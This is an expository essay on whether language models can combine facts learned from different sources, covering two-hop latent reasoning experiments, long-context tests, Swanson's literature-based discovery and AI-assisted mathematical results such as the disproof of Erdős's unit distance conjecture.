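A model that can read the documents does not need to compress them into vectors. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 texts and all 1,000 queries at once, and it answered every query correctly. But no model can read everything this way. A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, and the English Wikipedia alone has about 4.5 billion, 6,000 times as many.

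Models have also tended to overlook things in long contexts. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a model must find a particular one of eight very similar passages hidden in a long conversation. In contexts of about half a million to a million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 73.8% of the time, down from 91.5% in contexts half as long. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% at the longer length and 100% at the shorter one. The loss of accuracy in finding a passage has therefore nearly disappeared in at least one leading model. The test is weaker evidence of whether a model can notice that two passages hundreds of pages apart are relevant to each other when the question mentions neither.

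Designs that need less computation still have trouble at much shorter lengths. Standard models keep a record of every token in the context, so long texts take a lot of memory and computation. Linear models instead compress what they have read into a memory of fixed size. Allen-Zhu gave both kinds a few sentences stating people's birth years, scattered among 500 tokens of unrelated text, and asked for one of the years. Linear models that matched standard ones on ordinary exams were unreliable on this task, even with 8 billion weights. A model can thus do well on exams by using knowledge in its weights, even if it is weak at using its context.

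Agents get around many of these limits by searching repeatedly. For example, a user might ask for a coating that resists a certain acid, is safe in contact with food and costs less than a given amount. A single vector would have to express all three conditions, but an agent can search for each separately, switch between keywords and vectors, read the most promising pages and discard those that fail a condition. BrowseComp tests this ability with questions that typically combine five or more conditions, and GPT-6 Astra answered 91.5% of them. An agent can also keep notes and search its own earlier contexts when a task no longer fits in the current one, so a long project no longer depends on one summary of everything the agent has read.

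But BrowseComp's questions state their conditions, so the agent knows what to look for. A chemist who doesn't know that metallurgy is relevant won't mention it, and the agent won't search for it unless it recalls the connection from its weights. That recall still matters, and it runs in the reverse direction and often involves rare facts, where Calderon and colleagues found recall weakest. Written reasoning helps here too, but it has to start from a problem that doesn't name the answer's field.

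## Combining facts learned from different sources

A model that can recall two facts separately may still fail at a question that needs both. Researchers mostly study this with two-hop questions, which require using two facts in sequence. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a model needs to know that John Lennon performed the song and that Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. The question doesn't name Lennon, who is the bridge between the two facts. If the model learned one fact from a music critic and the other from a biographer, it combines their knowledge when it answers correctly, even if neither of them knew the answer.

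Some wrong answers to questions that combine two facts are failures of recall. If a model recalls each fact 80% of the time, independently, it recalls both only 64% of the time. But models also fail when they can answer both halves of the question. In 2023 Ofir Press and colleagues called the share of questions on which this happens the "compositionality gap". According to Abreu and colleagues, Press's team found that the gap did not shrink as models got larger.

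### Two lookups in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called its internal state. Each layer uses its own weights to update that state and can bring in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final state into probabilities for the next token. Information only moves up the stack, so a model that has to answer immediately gets one pass through its layers.

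Within that pass, the lower layers have to turn "the performer of *Imagine*" into a representation of Lennon, and higher layers have to look up his spouse. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, point out that this works only if the model stores the first fact in a lower layer than the second. If the weights that link the song to Lennon are in layer 20 and those that link Lennon to Ono are in layer 10, the state has already passed layer 10 by the time it represents Lennon.

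If a model stored each fact in a random layer, the two facts needed for a two-hop question would be in the right order half the time, so the model should answer about 50% of the questions for which it has both facts. It should do better if it stored some facts more than once. With two copies of the Lennon–Ono fact in random layers, at least one would come after the other fact two-thirds of the time.

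Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and taught them to four models, including GPT-4o, in 30 different wordings. For 450 of the chains, the training also included a question that required both facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born, along with its answer, so that the models could learn to combine them. On the other 243 chains, the models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and could usually answer the combined question if they first wrote down the spouse's name. When they had to answer immediately, they scored no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 to store the marriages in its lower layers and the birthplaces in higher ones, so that the facts would be in the right order, but it still answered at about chance level.

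Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a better explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 facts linking invented items. The training data included every fact on its own, but only 95% of the facts also appeared as parts of two-hop questions.

The model learned to answer new two-hop questions perfectly when both facts came from the 95%, even though training had never combined those particular facts. Later in training, it also began to answer questions in which only the second fact came from the 95%. But when it had seen the second fact only on its own, it stayed near chance however long training continued.

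To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues looked at the model's internal states. By layer 5, the state represented the bridge, so the first lookup had worked, but the upper layers failed at the second. When a model trains on a single fact like "Lennon's spouse is Ono", the lower layers already retrieve Ono, and the upper layers only have to convert that representation into a word. For single facts, a linear formula predicted the final state from the state at layer 5 almost perfectly, as one would expect if the upper layers only do this conversion. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to look up a fact starting from an internal representation of Lennon, which they had learned to do only for facts that had served as the second step in training.

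The most effective remedy was a looped transformer, which runs the text through the same layers twice. On the second pass, the representation of the bridge goes back into layers that look up facts. The looped model correctly answered 97% of questions whose second fact it had seen only in isolation, and 84% when that was true of both facts. On Wikidata facts written in ordinary sentences, the corresponding figures were between 62% and 79%.

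### Two experts with one fact each

Abreu and colleagues ran the test closest to pooled expertise. They reused their 5,000 clusters of invented facts, but this time each simulated expert knew only one cluster and wrote nothing false. They trained a model with 1 billion weights on 6 million paragraphs of single facts and up to 80,000 two-hop facts. Each two-hop fact lay within one expert's cluster, so the training text showed how to combine facts but included no combinations across experts. They then tested the model on about 65,000 two-hop questions whose facts belonged to different clusters, so no single expert could have answered any of them.

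The model answered 34% of these questions correctly. It knew nearly all the single facts, so missing knowledge explains few of its errors. Always giving the most common answer of the right kind, such as the commonest country when a question asks for a country, would have scored about 20%. If the model guessed this well whenever it failed to combine, the share c of questions on which it really combined the facts satisfies

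c + (1 − c) × 0.20 = 0.34,

which makes c only about 18%.

Abreu and colleagues also explain why a model would learn to combine at all. It could memorise each of the D two-hop facts in its training text, or it could store the F single facts and learn a general rule for chaining them, at some fixed cost κ. If training favours the simpler solution, the model should learn the rule once

D ≥ F + κ.

The experiment had 54,500 single facts and 80,000 two-hop facts, so the condition held unless the rule was very complex. Accuracy rose steadily as Abreu and colleagues added two-hop examples, but a model that had fully learned the rule would have scored far above 34%. The preference for simple solutions therefore seems weaker in practice than in the theory.

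As experts become narrower, there is more to gain from combining what they know, but their writing gives a model fewer examples of how to combine it. Suppose four facts lead to an item and four lead away from it, which makes 16 possible chains. An expert who knows all eight facts can write about all 16. If the facts are split among four experts, so that each knows one fact leading in and one leading out, their writing can contain only four of the chains.

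Writing the intermediate step raised accuracy to over 60%. Asked which award the screenwriter of an invented film had received, the model now wrote the screenwriter's name, followed by the award. If g(a, r) is the item that stands in relation r to a, a direct answer requires the model to work out

g(g(film, screenwriter), award)

in one pass. With the name written down, it works out g(film, screenwriter) in one pass and g(name, award) in another. One expert wrote about the screenwriter of the film and another wrote about the screenwriter's award, so each pass asks for something that was in the training text. Writing the step thus replaces one act of combining with two acts of recall.

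The reason the score stopped at around 60% is less clear. Two steps that each succeeded 78% of the time would produce that result. The model may have recalled facts less reliably when answering questions than when completing sentences like those it had trained on, as Allen-Zhu and Li's models did with biographies.

### Which facts a model can combine

In Balesni and colleagues' main experiment, both facts were new to the models. The task was easier when the two facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the model's context, and Llama 3 could then answer some two-hop questions immediately. It was also easier when only one of the facts was new. After learning that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama 3 could sometimes name the creator of her favourite language. Across 63 kinds of question like this, it recalled the new fact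 more than 99% of the time and the familiar one about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions, or about 30% of those for which it could recall both facts.

This surprised Balesni and colleagues, who did not explain it, but it fits what Zhang and colleagues found later. In the questions about Nadia, the familiar fact comes second. The web mentions the creator of Scala in many contexts, some of which probably refer to the language without naming it, so training would have taught the model to look up that fact as a second step. The model had no such training with Hay's birthplace. This may also explain the result in Abreu and colleagues' test, where many facts could have served as the second step of a chain within one expert's cluster.

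Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested the effect of practice more directly. They invented 100,000 people, each with a friend and an enemy, and trained small models on their biographies. For some of the people, the training text also included combined facts, such as when a person's friend was born, while for the rest it included only single facts. With the best of nine ways of writing the combined facts, the model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about the first group but only 1% about the second, although it recalled 82% of the single facts about the second group. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about 1% for both groups.

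The 1% is more informative than the 76%, because the training text stated combined facts about the first group and some of the correct answers may have been recall. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people, not a general method of combining facts. Accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of the practice text. It stayed at 2% when sentences named the friend before giving the friend's birthday, but rose to 54% when they left out the friend's name, as the test questions did.

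Zhang and colleagues' results are more encouraging for pooling, because their model could combine two facts that no training example had combined, as long as the second fact had been the second step in some other training example. A principle of metallurgy that textbooks apply to dozens of problems should meet that condition, but a finding that appears in a single paper probably would not. A model is also less likely to recall such a finding.

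### What larger models manage without writing

Most of these experiments used small models or newly taught facts, and large models might do better with facts they learned in training. This is hard to test because a correct answer doesn't prove that the model combined facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" may have appeared together so often in the training data that a model answers correctly without using any facts about the Olympics. To rule this out, the researchers removed questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

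Putting invented facts in the context also avoids the problem. Allen-Zhu gave models the birth years of three people, stated that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of one of these others. The task took seven short sentences, and guessing among the three years would score 33%. The models had 1.3 to 8 billion weights and had trained on one to two trillion tokens. Nearly all of them scored within five percentage points of guessing. Only standard transformers with 8 billion weights did better, at about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the sentences. The same models could repeat a birth year stated in the context at least 99% of the time when there was no unrelated text.

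These models had finished only the first stage of training and had seen much less text than commercial models. Llama 3, the same size as the largest of them, trained on far more text and could combine some facts in its context. DeepSeek-V4 has 200 times as many weights. The near-failure at 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens therefore shows how late the ability appears in training, but it doesn't set a limit for the models that people use.

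Frontier models can combine familiar facts in a single pass. In early 2026 Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions without written reasoning, compared with about 10% and 4% for GPT-4. One question asked which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Few texts would mention both Tesla's age and that element, so a shortcut is unlikely, and always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5%. The three-hop score is about what we would expect if each extra link succeeded 60% of the time, since 0.6 × 0.6 is 36%. Gemini achieved these scores when the numbers from 1 to 300 were added after the question, and scored 46% and 18% without them. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the model more positions at which to compute.

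GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains. In September 2026 the researcher Rohan Subramani compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 questions, most of them newly written, and had both models answer without written reasoning. In one series, every question pointed to the same city, whose airport bears an inventor's name. The models had to count the letters in that inventor's surname and give the chemical element with that atomic number. The questions differed in how they identified the city.

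| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Astra has surely learned that Einstein was born in Ulm, yet it gave two thirds fewer correct answers when it also had to use this fact. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage chains of four or five facts, and Sol two or three. The test was informal, and each model answered each question only 20 to 50 times, but the gap between the models is too large to be due to chance.

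Broader tests also show a jump. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task can take people before a model without written reasoning fails at it more than half the time. That limit was about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and had been doubling every 373 days. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes, an increase that would have taken two to four years at the earlier rate. Chains of facts seem unusually hard to work through in a single pass, though. Subramani thinks a person who knew the relevant facts would need less than two minutes to answer the questions Astra missed.

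Nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence why Astra is so much better. OpenAI attributes the gain to a more intelligent model. Subramani finds this unsatisfying, because following more links in one pass must involve a specific mechanism. He suggests that Astra is a looped transformer, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' experiments, in which looping largely repaired the second lookup. But the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka calls the claims about Astra's architecture rumours, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

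### What written reasoning repairs

In normal use, models can write out their steps, which removes most of the difficulties described so far. Once "John Lennon" is in the context, it no longer matters whether the model stores the Lennon–Ono fact in an early or a late layer, because the model starts a new pass through all its layers for the next token. The lower layers also receive Lennon as an ordinary name, the form in which they learned to look up facts about him, so the model doesn't need practice using that fact as a second step. The failures of small models in a single pass are therefore weak evidence about whether an AI system can combine two known facts when it can write out its steps.

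Long chains still accumulate errors. If each written step is right 95% of the time and no later step corrects a mistake, a chain of ten steps is right 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. At 99% per step, the chain is right about 90% of the time. Combining facts in a single pass remains useful because a model that combines two links per written step needs half as many steps, as Allen-Zhu notes.

Choosing what to write down is harder. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on Wikipedia articles, then asked questions that each required several of the articles. The models had to write out the articles they considered relevant before answering, so they did not have to combine anything in a single pass. On one set of questions, only 66% to 76% of the articles they chose were needed. Half of the wrong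 choices were real articles that weren't needed, and the other half were made-up titles. On another set, over 92% of the choices were right.

Training on related articles side by side helped. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, putting two articles in each training sequence instead of one raised the share of correct choices from 71% to 76% and the share of correct answers from 64% to 72%. But the models became worse at reproducing the articles' contents when a sequence held too many. When Prato and colleagues put ten articles in a sequence, one small model got the text wrong in 47% of the articles it had correctly chosen, compared with 13% when they put in four.

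Prato and colleagues grouped articles using the lists that came with the questions, so somebody had already judged these articles to be related. Balesni and colleagues' models had similar help when both facts came from one document. Textbooks and review articles provide such help within a field by putting related findings next to each other, but it is mostly missing between distant fields because few people have written about both.

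Two-hop questions reveal even more about which facts to combine, because their wording specifies each step. For example, a model asked which award a film's screenwriter received must first find the screenwriter. A question about why a coating fails does not specify the steps. Written reasoning cannot make up for this by checking every combination of facts the model has learned, because a million facts form about 500 billion pairs. It does make combining facts reliable once the model has identified the relevant ones.

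## Discoveries that join distant fields

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, connected two groups of medical papers that didn't cite each other. One group was about Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the small arteries in the fingers tighten until blood stops reaching them. These papers reported that patients tended to have thick blood and platelets that clump easily. The other group was about fish oil, which helps blood flow more freely and makes platelets less sticky. Together, the papers implied that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, describes this as a hypothesis that nobody had proposed before.

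The facts form a chain, as in a two-hop question. One literature linked fish oil to the state of the blood, another linked the state of the blood to Raynaud's, and no paper linked fish oil to Raynaud's. Swanson called such links "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* reports that Swanson later found others, including one between magnesium and migraine.

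Physicians at Albany Medical College soon tested fish oil on 32 patients, some of whom took olive oil as a placebo. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that after six weeks of fish oil, the median time before cold brought on an attack rose from 31 to 47 minutes. The treatment helped patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not those whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease. Swanson cited the trial as support for the method. But the physicians gave their own reason for trying fish oil, so they may have had the idea independently.

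A systematic search would have taken a long time to find the link between fish oil and Raynaud's, though the link looks obvious in hindsight. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that started from Raynaud's and ranked everything connected to it through shared terms. Fish oil ranked 1,025th by number of shared connections and 1,512th by a statistical measure of how informative those connections were. For migraine, magnesium ranked 166th and 458th. Doctors already knew some of the higher-ranked links, but anyone working down these lists, which Swanson did not do, would still have had many candidates to consider first.

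### Why models that know so much connected so little

A language model trains on both groups of papers, so it seems well placed to find links like Swanson's. In a question quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorised nearly everything people know "haven't been able to make a single new connection" that led to a discovery. He thought even a moderately intelligent person with such a memory would notice when facts about two symptoms pointed to a cure. The economist Tyler Cowen had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them", but he later became less sure.

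Gwern's essay *LLM Daydreaming* gives an explanation similar to Cowen's joke. A model works only when somebody gives it a task, and an ordinary task doesn't require it to compare two unrelated facts. People's minds wander when they are idle, and occasionally they make a useful connection, but a model has no idle time. Its weights also stay fixed during use, so it can't build on a connection it happens to make.

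Gwern proposes a program that imitates daydreaming. It would pick two random items from a store of knowledge, prompt a model to look for a link between them, and use a model as a critic to score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The best results would go back into the store, where they could be paired with the other items.

The search would be expensive because a million facts form about 500 billion pairs. If a model wrote 1,000 tokens about each pair, the total would be 500 trillion tokens, or $500 million at a dollar per million tokens. Gwern guesses, using human daydreaming as a rough guide, that the process might make a model up to 20 times as expensive to use. Few customers would pay that much for an occasional insight.

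Sorting the results could be even harder than producing them. If one pair in a billion contains a valuable discovery, there would be 500 in total. If the critic recognises all 500 but wrongly approves one worthless pair in 10,000, it would also approve 50 million worthless pairs. Only about one approved pair in 100,000 would then contain a valuable discovery.

Starting from a known problem shrinks the search because it fixes one half of the pair. A million facts then give a million candidate pairs instead of 500 billion. Mathematics suits this approach well because it has long lists of open problems, and mathematicians can check a proposed proof without running a trial.

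### The unit distance problem

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. This result led JonLuca to call AI a possible new Renaissance man.

The problem is to find the maximum number of pairs, among n points on a flat surface, that can be exactly one unit apart. Five points can form at most seven such pairs. Mathematicians cannot find the exact maximum for large n, so they study how fast it grows as n increases.

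Erdős used a square grid. If neighbouring points are one unit apart, each point away from the edge has four partners at distance 1. A finer grid gives points more partners, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains. With a spacing of 1/5, a step of three spaces across and four up has length 1, because 3² + 4² = 5². Steps of length 1 in all possible directions give each point away from the edge 12 partners. In general, a spacing of 1/√m gives such a point as many partners as there are ways to write m as a² + b² with integers a and b, counting different signs and orders separately.

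The best choices of m are products of primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. Each new prime of this kind doubles the number of partners.

| m | Partners at distance 1 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8 |
| 5 × 13 = 65 | 16 |
| 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 | 32 |
| 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 = 32,045 | 64 |

But a larger m needs a larger grid, since otherwise many of the partners would lie outside it. On a 16 × 16 grid, m = 25 gives 976 pairs and m = 65 gives only 912. The number of points has to grow roughly in proportion to m, so the first doubling in the table takes about 13 times as many points, the second 17 times and the third 29 times. Doublings keep getting more expensive because the primes keep getting larger. Erdős showed that a grid of n points can have about

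n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs at distance 1, where c is a constant. The extra term in the exponent, c/log log n, shrinks towards zero as n grows.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Specifically, he proposed that for any ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The best proven upper bound was much higher, about n^(4/3), and had not improved since 1984.

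### How the disproof works

To refute the conjecture, one needs a way to double the number of partners per point repeatedly while multiplying the number of points by the same factor C each time. The number of partners per point would then grow like n^(log 2/log C), a fixed power of n. The model found a way to do this in algebraic number theory, which studies enlarged systems of numbers. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the model's proof, along with comments from each of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper.

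Each point on Erdős's grid corresponds to a Gaussian integer, a number a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In this system 5 is no longer prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). The doublings in the table occur because each prime that splits this way gives a choice of two factors.

A number field is a system of numbers made by adding roots, such as i or √5, to the ordinary fractions. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its members. The field that contains the Gaussian integers has degree 2, because two fractions, a and b, specify each member a + bi. In a suitable field of higher degree, a single prime such as 101 breaks into many pairs of factors, and each pair offers a separate choice. One prime can therefore supply more choices as the degree rises, with no need for larger primes.

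The proof has to turn these choices into points in a plane. In the fields it uses, each member has f coordinates, where f is half the field's degree and each coordinate is itself a point in a plane. The construction keeps the members that fit in a box of fixed size, then plots only one coordinate of each. The choices of factors produce steps that have length exactly 1 in every coordinate, so two points that differ by such a step are one unit apart in the plot. Because the step is equally short in the other coordinates, it rarely leads far outside the box.

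Alon and colleagues show that the number of points is at most B^f and that twice the number of pairs at distance 1 is at least A^f, with

A = uπR²/(4vδ²) and B = 9R²/δ².

Here R is the size of the box, δ is a lower limit on the spacing of the members, u^f is a lower limit on the number of unit steps, and v is an upper limit on how stretched the pattern of members is. If R, δ, u and v stay fixed while f grows, the number of pairs grows at least as fast as the number of points raised to the power log A/log B. That exponent is above 1 whenever A > B, which simplifies to u > 36v/π, so the construction works if the fields have enough unit steps relative to v.

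In most sequences of fields, v would grow with the degree and ruin the construction, but in the 1960s Golod and Shafarevich showed how to build an infinite tower of fields, each containing the one before, in which v stays bounded. Some choices of factors don't correspond to any actual number, but this loss is also at most a constant to the power f, so having more choices per prime makes up for it.

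The exponent in the short proof is only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but that is enough to refute the conjecture. Will Sawin, one of the nine, later raised it to 1.014, which is a gain of roughly 1% each time the number of points doubles, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*.

### Why mathematicians had missed it

The ingredients of the proof already existed. Hendrik Lenstra had used the same kind of tower to construct codes, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had built towers with stronger properties than the proof needs. Its method of producing unit steps resembles an argument Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used for a different purpose in number theory. The proof is unusually good evidence for pooling because we know which facts it needed, that they came from outside discrete geometry, and that the people working on the problem had not applied them to it.

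Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, lists four conditions that a human discoverer had to meet. The person had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to extend the grid to other number fields, and know enough of the relevant theory to see that suitable towers exist. Broad knowledge mainly helps with the last two. The first two require patience and independence from accepted opinion.

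The commentators' backgrounds suggest that few people had both the relevant knowledge and an interest in the problem. Melanie Matchett Wood and Arul Shankar, both number theorists, had not heard of the problem before seeing the solution. Timothy Gowers had thought about it a little, but had never considered trying to disprove the conjecture and lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail. Daniel Litt suggests that people working on such problems may have settled on a wrong belief, or may not know the field that holds the answer. If so, Litt writes, incentives to specialise "have cost us some high-quality science".

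Jacob Tsimerman is the most informative exception. Tsimerman knew the number theory, had heard the suggestion to look for a counterexample, and tried to build one from number fields of limited degree. Tsimerman also thought of letting the degree increase, but considered this "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. It involved many choices, such as the size of the primes and of the box, with little indication of which combination would work. Tsimerman thinks AI may have an advantage because it can explore such approaches for longer without getting overwhelmed.

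Sawin says an expert could reasonably have given up, because the natural way to extend Erdős's grid is to pick one number field and take larger and larger pieces of it. This gives exactly Erdős's bound whichever field one picks, so an expert who tried it would see no sign that a sequence of fields would do better. The model instead kept the size of the piece fixed and changed the field.

Gowers offers a way to measure how hard such a discovery is. Imagine giving an expert the shortest set of hints that would let them reconstruct the proof. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly

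2^k + t,

because an expert without hints could try all 2^k possible sets. Ten bits of hints mean about a thousand sets to try, and 30 bits mean about a billion.

For the unit distance problem, one hint would be to look for a counterexample. This hint can be written in one bit, since the alternative is to look for a proof, but Gowers points out that it gives more information than that to someone who firmly believes the conjecture. If experts gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, the hint would carry −log₂ 0.05 ≈ 4.3 bits. Another hint would be to generalise the known grid. A third, which Sawin suggested to Gowers, is to let the degree of the fields increase while keeping the primes bounded.

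Gowers thinks that even if experts needed a few more hints, the full list would be fairly short. He guesses that the proof Larry Guth and Nets Katz found for a related Erdős conjecture would have needed a much longer list, because it involved several surprising ideas. On this view, AI does best on problems that need only a few hints, each of which people would be unlikely to try. Its broad knowledge helps it find unusual hints, and its patience lets it follow them up.

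### Breadth, patience and doubt

Wood's comment is the main challenge to the idea that the model could do something people could not. Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had come together a month earlier to look for one and spent as much time on it as they spent studying the AI's solution. But without that solution, nobody had a particular reason to look for a counterexample, to assemble those experts, or to expect them to agree.

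If Wood is right, the model's advantage was that it made the problem easier to try. A human team has to coordinate before anyone knows whether there is something to find, and few number theorists would spend weeks on a conjecture they expect to be true. One model already had the relevant knowledge from both fields, so OpenAI could try the problem without persuading anyone.

Broad knowledge alone did not produce the result, as Tsimerman's attempt shows. The model had to know enough to recognise the right path, consider that the conjecture might be false, and make enough attempts to get through the many paths that fail. Shankar read the model's written reasoning and reports that most of it tried to construct a counterexample and went through ideas from a wide range of mathematics. Once the model reached the crucial idea, it worked out the proof methodically. Understanding AI adds that the model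 solved the problem only about half the time, even with the largest token budget OpenAI reported.

Soon after the announcement, the mathematician Xiao Ma found that GPT-5.5, a publicly available model, could also disprove the conjecture if it received a small hint. This supports Cowen's joke about not having asked, because the knowledge was already in the model but users had not prompted it toward the right approach.

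In *Stellar Colosseum*, Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) later gave the problem to a multi-agent system based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with internet access disabled. Over 15 rounds of exploration, the system saved partial results, objections and failed attempts for use in later rounds. It arrived at the central design of OpenAI's solution and produced a 22-page draft. The experiment shows that the discovery did not depend on one company's model or on a search engine. It is weaker evidence that the system would have found the result unprompted, because Lin and colleagues already knew that the conjecture was false and had good reason to persist.

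Mathematicians have also used the new connection themselves. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, which predicted that for any set of real numbers, either the sums or the products of its members must be very numerous. But Sawin found serious obstacles to applying the connection to the unit distance problem in three dimensions, because each helpful prime contributes much less there.

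### Answers that somebody had already published

The complete answers to some of AI's apparent discoveries were already in print, which is the simplest form of Swanson's undiscovered public knowledge. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student at Cambridge, announced that GPT-5.2 had solved Erdős Problem 333. A few hours later, another user of Bloom's website pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper.

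Others looked for such answers on purpose. Scientific American describes how the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the Erdős problems and got a reference to an existing solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke then used it to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. In a few months from October 2025, AI tools helped move about 100 problems to the "solved" list, mostly by finding old papers. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had used Gemini on 700 conjectures listed as open on Bloom's website, solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine others.

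Finding an existing solution in the literature requires less than combining ideas from distant fields, but it is still useful. A paper may solve a problem under another name, or as a minor step towards something else, and a mathematician searching for the problem's usual wording would miss it. A model that recognises the same question in different words can save people from solving it again. Because existing solutions can be hard to find, claims of discovery need a thorough literature search. A model that produces an old proof may have worked it out afresh or recalled it from training, and readers can't tell which from the proof alone.

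### Borrowed and new ideas in later proofs

Results came much faster in the second half of 2026. On August 1, OpenAI announced ten advances in mathematics by an early version of Astra. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. One advance concerned the soficity problem, which asks whether rearrangements of finite sets can approximate every group, a basic kind of structure in algebra. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The article attributes the result to superhuman patience in assembling pieces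 rather than a profound intellectual leap.

That contrast may be too sharp. Swanson's discovery also consisted of assembling pieces, as does much respected human work. How far apart the pieces were matters more for the pooling argument. One specialist is much more likely to know two recent papers on closely related questions than to know both plane geometry and towers of number fields, so the soficity result is weaker evidence of breadth.

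In October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so these did not need a team of models with different specialities. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model made progress on roughly 9% of the approximately 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed, fully solving 63% of the 372 and settling special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of the kind of computing offered with ChatGPT's most expensive subscription.

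The release also limits how far Gowers's explanation of the May result applies. Gowers was relieved that the model found a counterexample rather than a proof, since a machine might find one by trying many things and getting lucky. Only 21% of the October results are counterexamples. Willingness to doubt a conjecture was important in May, but it can't explain most of what the newer model did.

One of the October papers concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It proves that the function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Earlier work had excluded zeros from only a narrowing sliver of that region. Leech and colleagues quote the verdict "nothing much" on the paper's originality. The paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers that meet certain conditions, and describes its contribution as making two existing methods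 compatible. Yet the number theorist Frank Calegari said nobody had imagined proving such a result without proving the whole Riemann hypothesis. Familiar methods can therefore lead to a result that experts did not expect, though these methods seem to come from within number theory.

The same release also covers Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which connects number theory with computability, the study of what algorithms can do. The problem asks whether one algorithm could tell, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they could not find a simple enough definition of the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's proof does not need such a definition and relies on two other new results from the release. It looks less like borrowing than the unit distance disproof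 does, because it gets around the step that had stopped everyone else.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself followed on November 20. The hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it working with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof, which consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step. Several independent checking programs confirmed the proof.

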